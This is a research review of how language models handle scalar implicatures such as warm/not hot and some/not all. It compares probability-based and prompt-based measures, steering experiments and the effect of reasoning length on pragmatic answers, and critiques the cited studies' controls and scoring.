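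The results support the claim that knowing which adjective is stronger isn't enough to produce human-like answers. They are weaker evidence that this knowledge is necessary. Grice's reasoning clearly requires it, but in all 152 questions Mary uses the weaker adjective and the conclusion contains the stronger one, so a model could score well without working out which was which. Reversed questions, in which Mary says "unsolvable" and the conclusion denies "hard", would have identified such a model.

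### What newer models add

If a 2026 model answered as GPT-4 did on likely/certain, the reason would probably not be that it didn't know which word is stronger. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared the numbers that several models attach to such words with a benchmark drawn from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people and placed the extremes correctly. They varied most on "possible", which people also find hard to pin down.

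There is less evidence on other scales. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) found that Claude Haiku compressed the differences between ten intensity words when it turned them into numbers, but the study had no human answers for comparison, and people may do the same. No one appears to have repeated the whole design of Lin and colleagues on newer models. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Flan-T5 again, with 100 sentences for each of 60 scales, but used smaller versions than the one that scored 0.816.

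In October 2026, Kou and colleagues tested the same models with different amounts of reasoning before they answered. They asked what a speaker believes, and treated true-or-false questions separately because the literal answer to those is strictly correct. On scales such as good/excellent, more reasoning raised the share of pragmatic answers by 7.5 percentage points for GPT-5 and 20.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model's knowledge of the words is the same at either setting, so the change must come from how it uses that knowledge.

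## Reading the inference from a model's probabilities and from its answers

GPT-4's "Not necessarily" about "likely" and "certain" was an answer to a question, but researchers with access to a model's probabilities can test for the inference without asking one. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. If a model has learned from text that people who call soup "warm" often mean that it isn't hot, its probabilities may reflect this even when its answers don't.

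### The surprisal of the word left unsaid

In *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*, Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023) used models' probabilities to explain when people draw the inference. After "The movie was good", for example, "amazing" is a likelier alternative than "funny". If the availability of alternatives matters, listeners should draw the inference more often the more they expect the strong term.

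To estimate this expectation, the researchers added "but not" to each sentence and measured the surprisal of the strong term in the next position:

surprisal(hot) = −log P(hot | The soup is warm, but not)

Low surprisal means that the model assigns the word a high probability. The measure resembles Pankratz and van Tiel's counts of phrases like "warm but not hot" on the web, but unlike those counts, it can vary with the sentence, for example depending on whether "warm" describes soup or the weather. For most scales the researchers used GPT-2, a 2019 model that predicts each word from the words before it. For some/all they used BERT, which can fill a gap in the middle of a sentence, as in "I like some, but not ___, country music".

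This word-based version has a weakness. After "The elephant is big, but not", GPT-2 gives "huge" a higher probability than "enormous", the word in the human experiment. A listener who thinks of "huge" has the right idea and would probably also agree that the elephant is not enormous. Hu and colleagues therefore added a concept-based version, which averages the probabilities of many candidate words, weighted by their similarity to the strong term:

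concept surprisal = −log [ Σ P(a) × sim(a, strong) ÷ Σ sim(a, strong) ]

Here a runs over the candidates, which are 1,000 common adjectives when the scale is adjectival, and sim is the cosine between fixed word vectors. In an invented example with three candidates, "huge" has a probability of 0.10, "grey" 0.02 and "enormous" 0.01, and their similarities to "enormous" are 0.8, 0.1 and 1. The average probability, weighted by similarity, is 0.092 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.048. With natural logarithms, the concept surprisal is 3.0, compared with 4.6 for the word "enormous" alone.

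If the idea is right, surprisal should correlate negatively with how strongly or how often people draw the inference. The table gives the correlations:

| Human data | Material | Word surprisal | Concept surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degen | some/all, 1,363 sentences | −0.40 | −0.43 |
| Ronai and Xiang | 57 scales | −0.36 | −0.40 |
| Pankratz and van Tiel | 50 scales | not significant | −0.34 |
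| Gotzner and colleagues | 67 scales | not significant | −0.42 |
| van Tiel and colleagues | 39 scales | not significant | −0.17, not significant |

The concept version did better throughout. For some/all, it still predicted the ratings after the researchers added the features Degen had found, such as "some of the", while the word version added no predictive power. Both versions failed on one set, and Hu and colleagues point to its small size and its ten ratings per sentence as possible reasons.

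BERT was not trained on human ratings here, but its expectations carry some of the information that Schuster and colleagues' network learned from ratings. They carry much less than that network's predictions, which correlated with the ratings at 0.78. The correlation of −0.42 across scales accounts for about 17% of the variance, whereas the five properties of adjective pairs that Gotzner and colleagues used accounted for 62% on nearly the same pairs.

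GPT-2 is also an imperfect model of a listener. Its surprisals correlated at only −0.36 with how often people supplied the strong term in Ronai and Xiang's dialogues. Better models might match people more closely, but some of the variation in how often people draw the inference has nothing to do with alternatives. Hu and colleagues give an example from Daniel Lassiter in which people told that a movie started at 2:30 will agree that it did not finish at 2:30, because movies take time.

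These results don't establish that GPT-2 draws scalar implicatures. The added "but not" already denies the stronger statement, and GPT-2 only has to predict the next word. Hu and colleagues set out to test whether models capture the variation in human inferences, which they distinguish from testing whether models interpret sentences pragmatically.

### When probabilities and answers disagree

To answer a question about language, a model has to understand the question and report a judgment as well as know the language. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested how much this matters. To find out whether a model knows that "keys" takes a plural verb, a researcher can compare the probabilities it assigns to "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to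 come next. A model that reported its own expectations perfectly would give the same result both ways.

Hu and Levy compared reading a model's probabilities with asking it questions. They used four tasks, from predicting a word to choosing the more grammatical of two sentences, and tested three Flan-T5 models and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Reading probabilities nearly always worked at least as well as asking questions, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. None of their tasks involved implicature, but the warning applies to GPT-4's many "no" answers. It is hard to act on with commercial models, though, because companies can restrict access to probabilities, as OpenAI did when it stopped providing the probabilities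 of arbitrary words for one of its GPT-3.5 models.

The advantage of probabilities shrinks or reverses in larger models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Comparing probabilities identified the grammatical sentence more often than questioning the model did in models below 70 billion parameters, but less often in larger ones, including those with 70 billion. The two methods agreed only weakly on individual pairs, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A model's answers also matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a model that differed only in its random initialization. So answers don't seem to be a noisy report of a model's probabilities, and researchers can't use one to estimate the other.

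Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, offers a reason why asking a model to choose between two sentences can work better than comparing their probabilities. The paper tested emphasis. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" answers "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" doesn't. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, chose the right sentence up to 95% of the time, well above its score by probabilities. Pasternak suggests that models rarely produce capitals or bold type unprompted, so both sentences are unlikely and comparing their probabilities is less reliable. When random symbols such as "$:#" replaced the usual emphasis, scores from probabilities fell more than scores from forced choices, as this explanation predicts.

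Pasternak loosely compares a model's probabilities to speaking and its answers to understanding. Listeners infer scalar implicatures, and speakers seldom spell them out, so comparing the probabilities of whole sentences may be a poor way to look for them.

### Sixty scales and four ways of scoring them

In May 2026, Ye-eun Cho's *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* applied Hu and Levy's comparison to scalar diversity. Cho took 60 scales from Ronai and Xiang's *What could have been said?* and used GPT-4o to write 100 sentences for each, for a total of 6,000 items. Cho tested three sizes of Flan-T5 and three of Alibaba's Qwen2, whose versions had 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

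For the direct measure, Cho compared the probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good", and counted a higher probability for the first as pragmatic. Cho also asked the model what one can conclude from "The movie is good", using three formats: a simple question, an instruction to "a helpful writing assistant", and a longer version that put the candidate conclusion first. Cho used each format in two experiments. In one, the model judged the two conclusions separately, and Cho compared the probability of "yes" for each. In the other, the model saw both conclusions, numbered 1 and 2, and chose one.

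The direct measure gave lower scores than the questions almost everywhere, and very low ones for Qwen, probably in part because the pragmatic sentence contains an extra word. Suppose that after "The movie is good. The movie is", a model gives "excellent" a probability of 2% and "not" 5%, and that it gives "excellent" 10% after "not". "Not excellent" then has a probability of 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, a quarter of the probability of "excellent". Hu and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because "but not" is already in the text and only the probability of the next word counts.

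Scores from the direct measure and from the questions were nearly unrelated. Their correlations ran from −0.11 to 0.27 when models judged one conclusion at a time, and from −0.15 to 0.24 when they chose between two. At the highest correlation, one measure accounts for about 7% of the variance in the other.

Cho also calculated how much each model's preference for the pragmatic sentence changed across the 60 scales. A slope of zero means that the model treated all the scales alike:

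| Model | Direct measure | Judging one conclusion | Choosing between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 small | −1.52 | −0.25 to −0.39 | −1.15 to −2.05 |
| Flan-T5 base | −1.90 | −1.40 to −2.21 | −1.49 to −2.01 |
| Flan-T5 large | −1.17 | −1.40 to −2.37 | −2.16 to −2.28 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | −0.28 | −0.54 to −2.06 | 0 in all three formats |
| Qwen2 1.5B | −0.31 | −1.46 to −1.58 | 0 in all three formats |
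| Qwen2 7B | −0.29 | −1.21 to −2.25 | 0, −0.003 and −1.91 |

A steeper slope doesn't always mean that a model is more like people. The slopes seem to be in percentage points per scale. If so, a steady decline from 95% to 2.5%, the range Ronai and Xiang found for people on 60 scales, would have a slope of about −1.6. A model that always preferred the pragmatic sentence for 30 scales and never for the other 30 would have a slope of −2.5. Flan-T5 large, at −2.37, is close to this all-or-nothing pattern.

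The slopes also do not show that models and people agree on which scales favour the inference. Cho ordered the scales by "their tendency to trigger pragmatic interpretations", which could mean the tendency in people or in the model. No slope is positive, and several are close to the steepest possible, as one would expect if the scales were ordered separately for each model by its own results. If so, the slope measures only how much a model's preferences vary across scales. Cho does not report a correlation with human rates, which would have been more useful.

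### Near-perfect scores without scalar diversity

When the Qwen models chose between two conclusions, several of their scores approached 100%, but the slope was zero or almost zero in eight of the nine combinations of Qwen model and question format. The high scores alone therefore don't show that the models are excellent pragmatic reasoners. Given scalar diversity, a model that gives the pragmatic answer every time departs from human behaviour. It scores highly because the scoring counts that answer as correct for every scale, as IMPPRES does.

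The model may not have drawn any inference, because the pragmatic conclusion was always option 1 and Cho reports no run with the order reversed. A model that always answered "1" would score 100% with a slope of exactly zero. Hu and Levy, Song and colleagues, and Pasternak all ran both orders to guard against such habits. The smallest Qwen model also varied as little as the 1.5-billion-parameter one, which fits a habit better than subtle reasoning about speakers.

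The options favour the pragmatic answer too. Cho treats "The movie is excellent" as the literal reading of "The movie is good", but a literal reader would say that neither conclusion follows and, without that option, would have to guess. It isn't certain which answer people would choose from the same options, because the human rates come from yes-or-no questions. Many might choose "excellent" because of negative strengthening.

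A useful control is to remove the sentence that should trigger the inference. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, asked models whether implied statements were true or false, with the options in both orders. The strongest models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people on 46 some/all items from telephone conversations. But models also often picked the implied statement without seeing the context or the speaker's words, apparently because it was plausible anyway. Repeating Cho's questions without "The movie is good" would show how much of Qwen's score depends on that sentence.

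A model's answers can also be less graded than human judgments, even when the question allows graded answers. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), people's ability ratings for sentences with "only" averaged 4.31, while a language model gave the maximum of 5 every time.

### Pushing a model's vectors toward "not hot"

Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, used neither sentence probabilities nor answers. In this study, which first appeared in April, Cho changed the vectors that a model computes for a sentence and checked which reading they then resembled. The method, called steering, works as follows for warm/hot:

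1. Take the model's vectors for "The soup is warm" (h), "The soup is not hot" (p) and "The soup is hot" (l).
2. Average the difference p − l over a few examples of each scale to get a single direction, v.
3. Shift the first vector along this direction: h′ = h + αv. The number α sets the strength of the shift.
4. Count the result as pragmatic if h′ has a higher cosine with p than with l.

Cho did this with Llama 3, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and OLMo. Before the shift, few sentences counted as pragmatic. A shift with the same α for every scale made most of them count as pragmatic, but it erased the differences between scales. The order of the scales after the shift was unrelated to their order before it, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.05. In a graded version, Cho sorted the scales into five groups, A to E, and used a larger α for the higher groups. The correlations then rose to 0.27 for Qwen2 and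 0.38 or 0.39 for the other three.

The general rise in pragmatic readings is close to a matter of arithmetic. If p and l are about equally long, h′ is closer to p whenever

h · (p − l) + α v · (p − l) > 0

Since v is an average of differences like p − l, the second term is normally positive, and a large enough α will move almost any sentence across the line. The direction v may also mostly represent negation rather than implicature, because "The soup is not hot" differs from "The soup is hot" only by "not".

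Cho doesn't explain how the scales got their grades, but the lists in the paper give a strong hint. Group A contains the top pairs from the human rankings in the source studies, such as cheap/free and painful/deadly, and group E contains pairs from the bottom, such as small/tiny. The grades therefore seem to be human implicature rates in five steps, and Cho fed them into the model through α. For Llama 3, the share of sentences that counted as pragmatic rose by these amounts:

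| Group | Example | Uniform shift | Graded shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | cheap/free | 83 points | 83 points |
| B | warm/hot | 92 points | 79 points |
| C | good/excellent | 81 points | 30 points |
| D | big/enormous | 91 points | 4 points |
| E | small/tiny | 94 points | 0.1 points |

With equal shifts, the scales that people seldom enrich moved as easily as those they usually enrich. The decline in the last column therefore comes from the values of α that Cho chose. Assigning the scales to the groups at random would probably produce a similar decline. Group A has identical results in both columns for all four models, which implies that the uniform shift used group A's strength. So the comparison is between shifting every scale at that strength and shifting about four-fifths of them more weakly.

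This also helps explain the correlations of 0.27 to 0.39. They compare each scale with itself before and after the shift, though Cho presents them as evidence that the response follows the grades. A weak shift leaves a scale near where it started, so it preserves some of the original order whatever the grades are. A better test would compare the models' preferences before any shift with human rates, or repeat the graded shift with shuffled grades.

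In the April abstract, Cho concluded that a model's internal vectors encode graded sensitivity to the scales. Cho dropped that sentence from the abstract of the July conference version, and the evidence supports removing it. Cho shifted only vectors already extracted from the models, so the study also does not show whether steering would change what a model writes.

The dataset behind the experiment, GraSD (Graded Scalar Diversity), combines 121 scales from four studies of people. For each scale, GPT-4o wrote 100 sets of three sentences, one weak, one strong and one negated. That makes 12,100 sets, or 36,300 sentences. The paper's figure of 121,000 matches neither number and is probably 12,100 with an extra zero.

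### Which measure for which question

Ronai and Xiang note that a listener can be uncertain about what else the speaker might have said and about whether to rule it out. Surprisal after "but not" gives evidence about the first kind of uncertainty. It is useful for studying why people draw the inference for one pair or sentence and not for another, and it works even with a small model that can't answer questions. It gives little evidence about the second kind, because "but not" already rules out the stronger statement.

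Someone who wants to know whether an assistant will take "The shows were good" to mean that they weren't great has to ask the assistant. This method is limited because the question itself mentions the stronger term, "great". Ronai and Xiang, in *Scalar inference calculation through the lens of degree estimates*, similarly criticize the standard human experiment because mentioning "excellent" makes participants consider an alternative they might not have thought of.

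Asking about one conclusion at a time lets the model give the literal answer that neither follows. If the model's probabilities are available, the probability of "yes" is more informative than the answer itself, because it can vary by degrees as human rates do. A probability of "yes" that rose and fell with the human rates across 60 scales would be much better evidence of human-like inference than a choice of "not excellent" every time.

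## What extra thinking does to the inference in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and users can often switch this thinking off or limit its length. In October 2026, Kou and colleagues varied the amount of thinking allowed and recorded which reading each model chose at each setting.

Theories of implicature disagree about whether more thinking should produce more implicatures. Relevance theorists hold that listeners have to work to get from "some" to "not all", which implies that it should. On Levinson's view, listeners draw the inference by default, so more thinking could produce fewer implicatures by giving them time to withdraw it. Experiments with people give the relevance theorists some support. Adults who reject "Some elephants are mammals" take longer than those who accept it, and fewer reject it under time pressure. But other experiments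 found no delay when the context made the stronger alternative obvious.

### One question, several amounts of thinking

In a typical item, the model read that a speaker had said "Some teenagers criticize Guy" and then saw a second statement, "Not all teenagers criticize Guy". It had to answer the question "Would you conclude that the speaker believes the second statement is true?" "Yes" counted as a pragmatic answer and "no" as a literal one. The items for "some" and "or" came from IMPPRES, and those for scales such as good/excellent came from the scalar diversity studies.

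Kou and colleagues tested 40 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and seven closed ones. Open models answered once with thinking off and once with thinking that ran to its natural end, up to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words). For models that always think, the researchers imitated "off" by inserting an empty thinking passage. For closed models they compared the lowest available setting with the highest. The result for each model is a difference in percentage points:

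effect of thinking = pragmatic answers with full thinking − pragmatic answers without it

### "Some" and "or" become more literal

Thinking made 30 of the 40 open models significantly less pragmatic on "some", on "or" or on both. Chance alone would produce only about two such models in 40, even though a model could qualify through either word. For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, pragmatic answers fell by 28.2 points on "some" and 36.4 on "or". These figures come from about 30 items per word, but a larger set with 300 per word gave a drop of 37.7 points for both. GPT-5's pragmatic answers fell by 20.6 points on "some" and 18.8 on "or" when its reasoning effort rose from minimal to high.

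Thinking did not make the models worse at every kind of implied meaning. With thinking, Qwen3-8B became 10.7 points more accurate on figurative language and 17.5 points more accurate on indirect answers, such as a reply about being bored at work to the question "Do you want a new challenge?"

Of the other ten open models, five showed no significant change, one became more literal only in the yes/no format, and four became more pragmatic. But in two of those four, Magistral-Small and an early version of openPangu, thinking mainly made the model more likely to answer "yes". When Kou and colleagues reworded the question so that "no" was the pragmatic answer, Magistral-Small's pragmatic answers fell by 52.9 points. The other two, Granite-3.3 and a small Nemotron model, became more literal when given three options.

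The "pragmatic" label in IMPPRES sometimes differs from what most people would say. In one of the dataset's reversed pairs, a speaker says "All teenagers criticize Guy", and the question is whether this speaker believes that "Some teenagers criticize Guy" is false. The pragmatic label is "yes", but Qwen3-8B answered "no", reasoning that a speaker who believes all of them do must also believe that some do. Many people would surely agree with the model. Overall figures can also combine opposite changes. In Qwen3.8-27B, thinking lowered pragmatic answers on "some" by 59.7 points when both sentences were negated and raised them by 56.2 when only the first was. Part of the fall in the overall figures may therefore be a move toward human answers.

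### Answers from an unfinished train of thought

Kou and colleagues tested when the reading changes by letting a model finish thinking, cutting the thinking text after its first 32, 128 or more tokens, adding the marker that ends the thinking, and asking for an answer. Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic answer to 35.8% of the "some" items with no thinking text, 52.0% after 128 tokens, and 1.1% with the full thinking text.

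Separate runs with fixed thinking budgets showed the same pattern. Compared with no thinking, a budget of 128 tokens raised pragmatic answers on "some" by 37.2 points, 512 tokens raised them by 5.1, and 1,024 tokens lowered them by 21.8. Comparing only no thinking with a short budget would have suggested that thinking makes this model more pragmatic.

The paper's title, *Entertain, then Cancel*, describes this rise and fall. The early rise is less common than the later fall. Qwen3-32B and Phi-4-reasoning showed only the fall, and Skywork-OR1 dropped within the first 32 tokens and then stayed level.

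The researchers also report that 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's "some" traces (the text of its thinking) gave a pragmatic answer at some early cut and a literal one at the end. This is a lenient measure, because one pragmatic answer at any of up to eight cuts was enough. The average curve is better evidence, since a model answering at random, with a 20% chance of being pragmatic at each cut, would give at least one pragmatic answer in 83% of traces with eight cuts.

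The answer a model gives after its reasoning is cut off does not necessarily match the answer the reasoning favored at that point. In one of the paper's examples, the model is asked whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts. Its reasoning is cut off after "maybe the answer is No", and it then answers "Yes".

The end marker may also fail to end the thinking. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted it early in four reasoning models and found that the models often kept reasoning in the answer. The more thinking the early marker had cut off, the longer this continued. Answers after the earliest cuts could therefore include extra reasoning. Kou and colleagues' second measure avoids this problem. They supplied the beginning of the answer and compared the probabilities of the two options, so the model could not write anything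 first.

The two measures gave different results for adjectives. In the Qwen3.5 models, pragmatic answers on the adjective-type scales jumped to more than 40% after 32 to 64 tokens and later returned to their original level. The literal option remained more probable throughout, and the probabilities changed little. There is therefore no good evidence that the models first adopt the pragmatic reading on these scales and later drop it.

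### Adjective-type scales

The scales from the diversity studies are mostly pairs of adjectives, with some verbs and other words. On these, thinking had no consistent effect:

| Model | Effect on "some" | Effect on adjective-type scales |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −37.2 | −7.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | +4.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −50.0 | −32.9 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | +7.5 |
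| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +20.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +41.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.3, not significant | +58.3 |

Kou and colleagues suggest that thinking leads models to treat "some" and "or" as the symbols of formal logic, in which "some" means "at least one". There is no such textbook rule for "good". Kou and colleagues' suggestion fits the results of *A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang and Ding, 2026), which tested models on arguments where traditional and modern logic disagree. For example, "All unicorns have horns" implies that some unicorns have horns in traditional logic, but not in modern logic, which allows that there may be no unicorns. Larger models leaned more toward modern logic, and thinking strengthened the shift.

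For the Qwen3 models, however, the starting rates explain much of why thinking made pragmatic answers more common in some models and less common in another. On the adjective-type items, thinking lowered the rate of pragmatic answers from 16.6% to 8.8% in Qwen3-4B, but raised it from 4.9% to 10.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 2.0% to 8.8% in Qwen3-14B. All three models ended within two points of each other, and the 4B model's rate fell because it had started higher. Qwen3-8B's rate could not have fallen by more than 4.9 points.

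The large drop in R1-Distill-Llama-8B is less certain than the Qwen3 results. This model always thinks, so the researchers compared its usual answers with those it gave after an empty thinking passage, which did not appear in its training. When they cut its thinking short, 39 to 54% of its answers were invalid.

Some of the increases may come from a greater readiness to answer "yes", which is the pragmatic answer in the usual form of the question. Kou and colleagues checked for this on the logical words by removing the speaker's sentence. GPT-5 then said "yes" 26.9 points more often at high effort than at minimal effort. Its fall on "some" is more convincing because it occurred despite this bias, but the 7.5-point rise on adjective-type scales is less convincing because the bias is in the same direction. They report no such check for the adjective-type scales, and they tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro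 only in the yes/no format.

The researchers also report results for the models they accessed through an API on a smaller category containing only gradable adjectives. In this category, the effect was 8.8 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead of 41.7, and zero for GPT-5 instead of 7.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose by 25 points, about as much as on the other scales. So for some of these models, the size of the effect depends heavily on which items are tested.

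### Closer to people, or just higher?

A higher average is not necessarily more human. Cho warned in April 2026 that pushing a model toward pragmatic readings indiscriminately could make it draw inferences that people seldom draw. The example below uses the human rates from the 43-scale study for two pairs and invented rates for a model:

| | cheap/free | small/tiny | Average | Mean distance from people |
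|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 4% | 52% | |
| Model without thinking | 5% | 5% | 5% | 48 points |
| Both scales rise | 10% | 10% | 10% | 48 points |
| Only cheap/free rises | 15% | 5% | 10% | 43 points |
| Only small/tiny rises | 5% | 15% | 10% | 53 points |

In all three cases with thinking, the average rises from 5% to 10%, much as it did in Qwen3-8B, but the model's responses become more like people's in only one of them.

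Kou and colleagues planned to compare their results with the human rate for each scale, and before the main experiments they predicted a correlation of at least 0.3 at the smallest amount of thinking. They list this test as "not run", although their items came with the human rates. The test would have covered only one amount of thinking, so it could not have shown whether more thinking improves the match.

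In the diversity studies, people drew the inference for about 35% of adjective items. Qwen3-8B is far below that with or without thinking. Thinking raised the average rate by 41.7 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 58.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their final rates must be at least that high. Both probably passed the human average, though the items include a few scales with higher human rates. Thinking lowered R1-Distill-Llama-8B's rate by 32.9 points, so it must have started at 32.9% or more, and thinking probably moved it away from the human average.

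People draw the inference far more often for "some" than for most adjectives, but Qwen3-8B showed the opposite order after full thinking. It gave the pragmatic answer to about 1% of the "some" items and 10% of the adjective-type items. The reversed and negated pairs in IMPPRES make this comparison rough, but they are unlikely to account for a gap that large.

### Predictions that failed

Kou and colleagues fixed their main predictions in advance and published the outcomes, including the unwelcome ones:

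| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Thinking produces more implicatures | Most open models produced fewer on "some" or "or" |
| Thinking makes small models more literal and large ones more pragmatic | Qwen3-32B fell by 51.3 points on "some" |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers causes the literal shift | The shift appeared at earlier stages of training |
| Irrelevant text before the question makes models more literal | Qwen3-8B became more literal, but Qwen3-14B became more pragmatic |
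| Words such as "technically" come just before the change of reading | They did so in 20.6% of the traces that changed, and 39.1% of the unchanged traces contained them too |
| A sentence about the speaker's intention restores at least half of the loss | It restored less than half in Qwen3-8B |

For adjectives, the differences linked to training were larger than most effects of thinking. The researchers tested successive versions of the open model OLMo-3 without any thinking. Before its developers trained it on worked examples of reasoning, the model preferred the pragmatic reading for 39.5% of the adjective-type items. Afterwards the figure was 5.3%, and later reinforcement learning hardly changed it. But training on reasoning did not always reduce this preference. A Qwen model trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 preferred the pragmatic reading for 46.8% of these items, compared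 with 32.9% for the model it came from. Developers' choice of training examples may therefore affect the inference more than a user's choice of thinking time.

The content of the thinking matters as well as its length. The test of the last prediction started each model's thinking with a fixed sentence about what the speaker intends to convey. This raised Qwen3-8B's rate of pragmatic answers on "some" from 0% to 12.8%, still below its 29.5% without thinking. The rate for the newer Qwen3.5-9B rose from 1.3% to 44.9%, slightly above its level without thinking. Sentences of the same length about careful reasoning or strict logic had much smaller effects on Qwen3.5-9B.

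In a later, exploratory experiment, Kou and colleagues took the answer after the first 128 tokens whenever a question concerned the beliefs of someone who had said "some" or "or". On one group of items, this raised Qwen3-8B's pragmatic answers from 1.2% to only 20.5%. They emphasize that the method loses no accuracy on questions with a literal answer, but it couldn't have, because they didn't apply it to those questions. The method also doesn't apply to adjectives.

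### A perfect score without the sentence

In July 2026, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested whether models recognize an implicature and whether they give it up when the speaker takes it back. The scalar part of their ImplicatureX dataset has 46 sentences with "some" from Degen's telephone conversations. In one, a speaker says some places "really nail them for tax". The model had to judge whether the interpretation "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax" was true or false. It then saw the same item with an added sentence, "I think they all do that now".

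A model counted as recognizing the implicature if it gave "true" a higher probability than "false". It counted as recognizing the cancellation if the added sentence lowered the probability of "true" by any amount. Several models scored 100% on recognition. The paper's introduction lists GPT-5.4 Thinking among the models that match people on these items, but in the detailed results that model scored 82.6% and people scored 100%.

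The human score of 100% comes from a lenient rule. Five people rated each interpretation from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted an item as recognized if its average rating was above the raters' own usual rating. In half of the items each person rated, the implicature had already been cancelled, which lowered that usual rating. When Degen asked a related question about the whole collection, only 45% of the ratings were above the midpoint. The two linguists who checked the new dataset also raised the human score by removing or repairing implausible items.

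Thinking usually lowered recognition and raised cancellation:

| Model | Recognition, thinking off → on | Cancellation, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 80.4% | 82.6% → 95.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.1% → 58.7% | 67.4% → 97.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.7% → 93.5% | 97.8% → 97.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.4% → 67.4% | 89.1% → 91.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.1% → 82.6% | 87.0% → 93.5% |

The Qwen3 models could use only 512 thinking tokens in this test. When Kou and colleagues repeated it on Qwen3-8B without that limit, recognition fell further, to 65.2%.

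Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues then removed the speaker's sentence and asked the models whether the interpretation was true according to their prior knowledge. In the full results, nine models still scored 100% on the scalar items, though the paper's text mentions only two, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Of the 28 models and settings, 15 scored higher without the sentence than with it. Llama 3.2 3B went from 47.8% with the sentence to 100% without it, and GPT-5.4 Thinking from 82.6% to 95.7%.

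Even without the sentence, a reader could safely guess that some but not all places tax heavily, so a model can choose the right answer without connecting "some" to "all". The control, which worded the question a little differently, doesn't prove that the models ignored the sentence when they had it. But a model that scores 100% without the sentence cannot score higher with it, so a high score doesn't show whether the model drew the inference.

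The same problem affects any dataset that asks whether an implied statement is true. Most coffee is not free, so "The coffee is not free" is a good guess even if nobody has called the coffee cheap. The size of the inference is the difference the speaker's words make:

contribution of the sentence = P("not free" | the speaker said "cheap") − P("not free" | no sentence)

This control would still be needed even if a model matched human rates across many sentences. Aparicio and Ronai found that people infer "not hot" less often for things that are usually hot. A model that relied only on how likely things are to be hot could reproduce part of that pattern while ignoring the word "warm". A good model should use these expectations, as people do, but they are separate from the implicature.

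### Whether a literal answer is a mistake

If someone reports that "some of the tests failed", an assistant is logically correct to think that all of them may have failed. Whether it has misunderstood the speaker depends on whether the speaker had seen all the results.

Kou and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a speaker had checked either every object or only some of them. A panel of annotators judged 24 of these scenarios. They found "some" misleading in all 12 where the speaker had checked every object and all had turned out the same way, and acceptable in all 12 where the speaker had checked only some. Most models' answers depended little on how much the speaker had checked. With thinking, Qwen3-32B's answers differed by only 4.2 points between the two kinds of scenario. OpenAI's larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, differed by 84.0 points at low effort but only 62.5 at high effort. This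 drop is harder to defend than a literal answer, because careful reflection should make a model's answers depend more on what the speaker knew.

The literal answer is right when the question is whether "Some elephants are mammals" is true or false. It is also right when the options are that the second sentence "must be true", "may be true or false" or "must be false", as in the three-way version of the test. But people can reasonably conclude that a speaker believes something without being certain of it, so the question about the speaker's beliefs is different. With more thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of pragmatic answers on the logical words rose by 19.2 points on the question about beliefs but fell by 9.7 points in the three-way version. A greater tendency to say "yes" explains much of the rise, but the three-way question also set a stricter standard.

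People's answers also depend on the question. In *Embedded implicatures?!?*, Geurts and Pouscoulous (2009) gave 29 Dutch students the sentence "Some of the B's are in the box on the left" in two tasks. When asked whether the sentence implied that not all the B's were there, 62% said yes, but only 34% rejected it as a description of a picture with all the B's in that box. They argue that asking about the implication inflates the rate, because it makes the stronger statement relevant and because people accept conclusions they would not have drawn unprompted. Results also depend on how the pictures are presented. *Embedded implicatures observed*, a reply to their paper, reports that readers preferred the stronger interpretation of "some" inside longer sentences when they could choose among several pictures, an effect Geurts and Pouscoulous had not found with single pictures.

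Offering only two answers can hide an implicature as well. *Linking Hypothesis and Number of Response Options Modulate Inferred Scalar Implicature Rate* (Jasbi, Waldon and Degen, 2019) reports an experiment in which a blindfolded character guessed "There is a cat or a dog on the card" when the card showed both. With the options "right" and "wrong", 38% of answers were "wrong". With five options, only 6% were "wrong", but 52% were "kinda right". Many people evidently found the guess not quite appropriate but didn't want to call it wrong. A model that has to answer "yes" or "no" cannot express that judgment, so it may lie behind some of the model's literal answers after long thinking.

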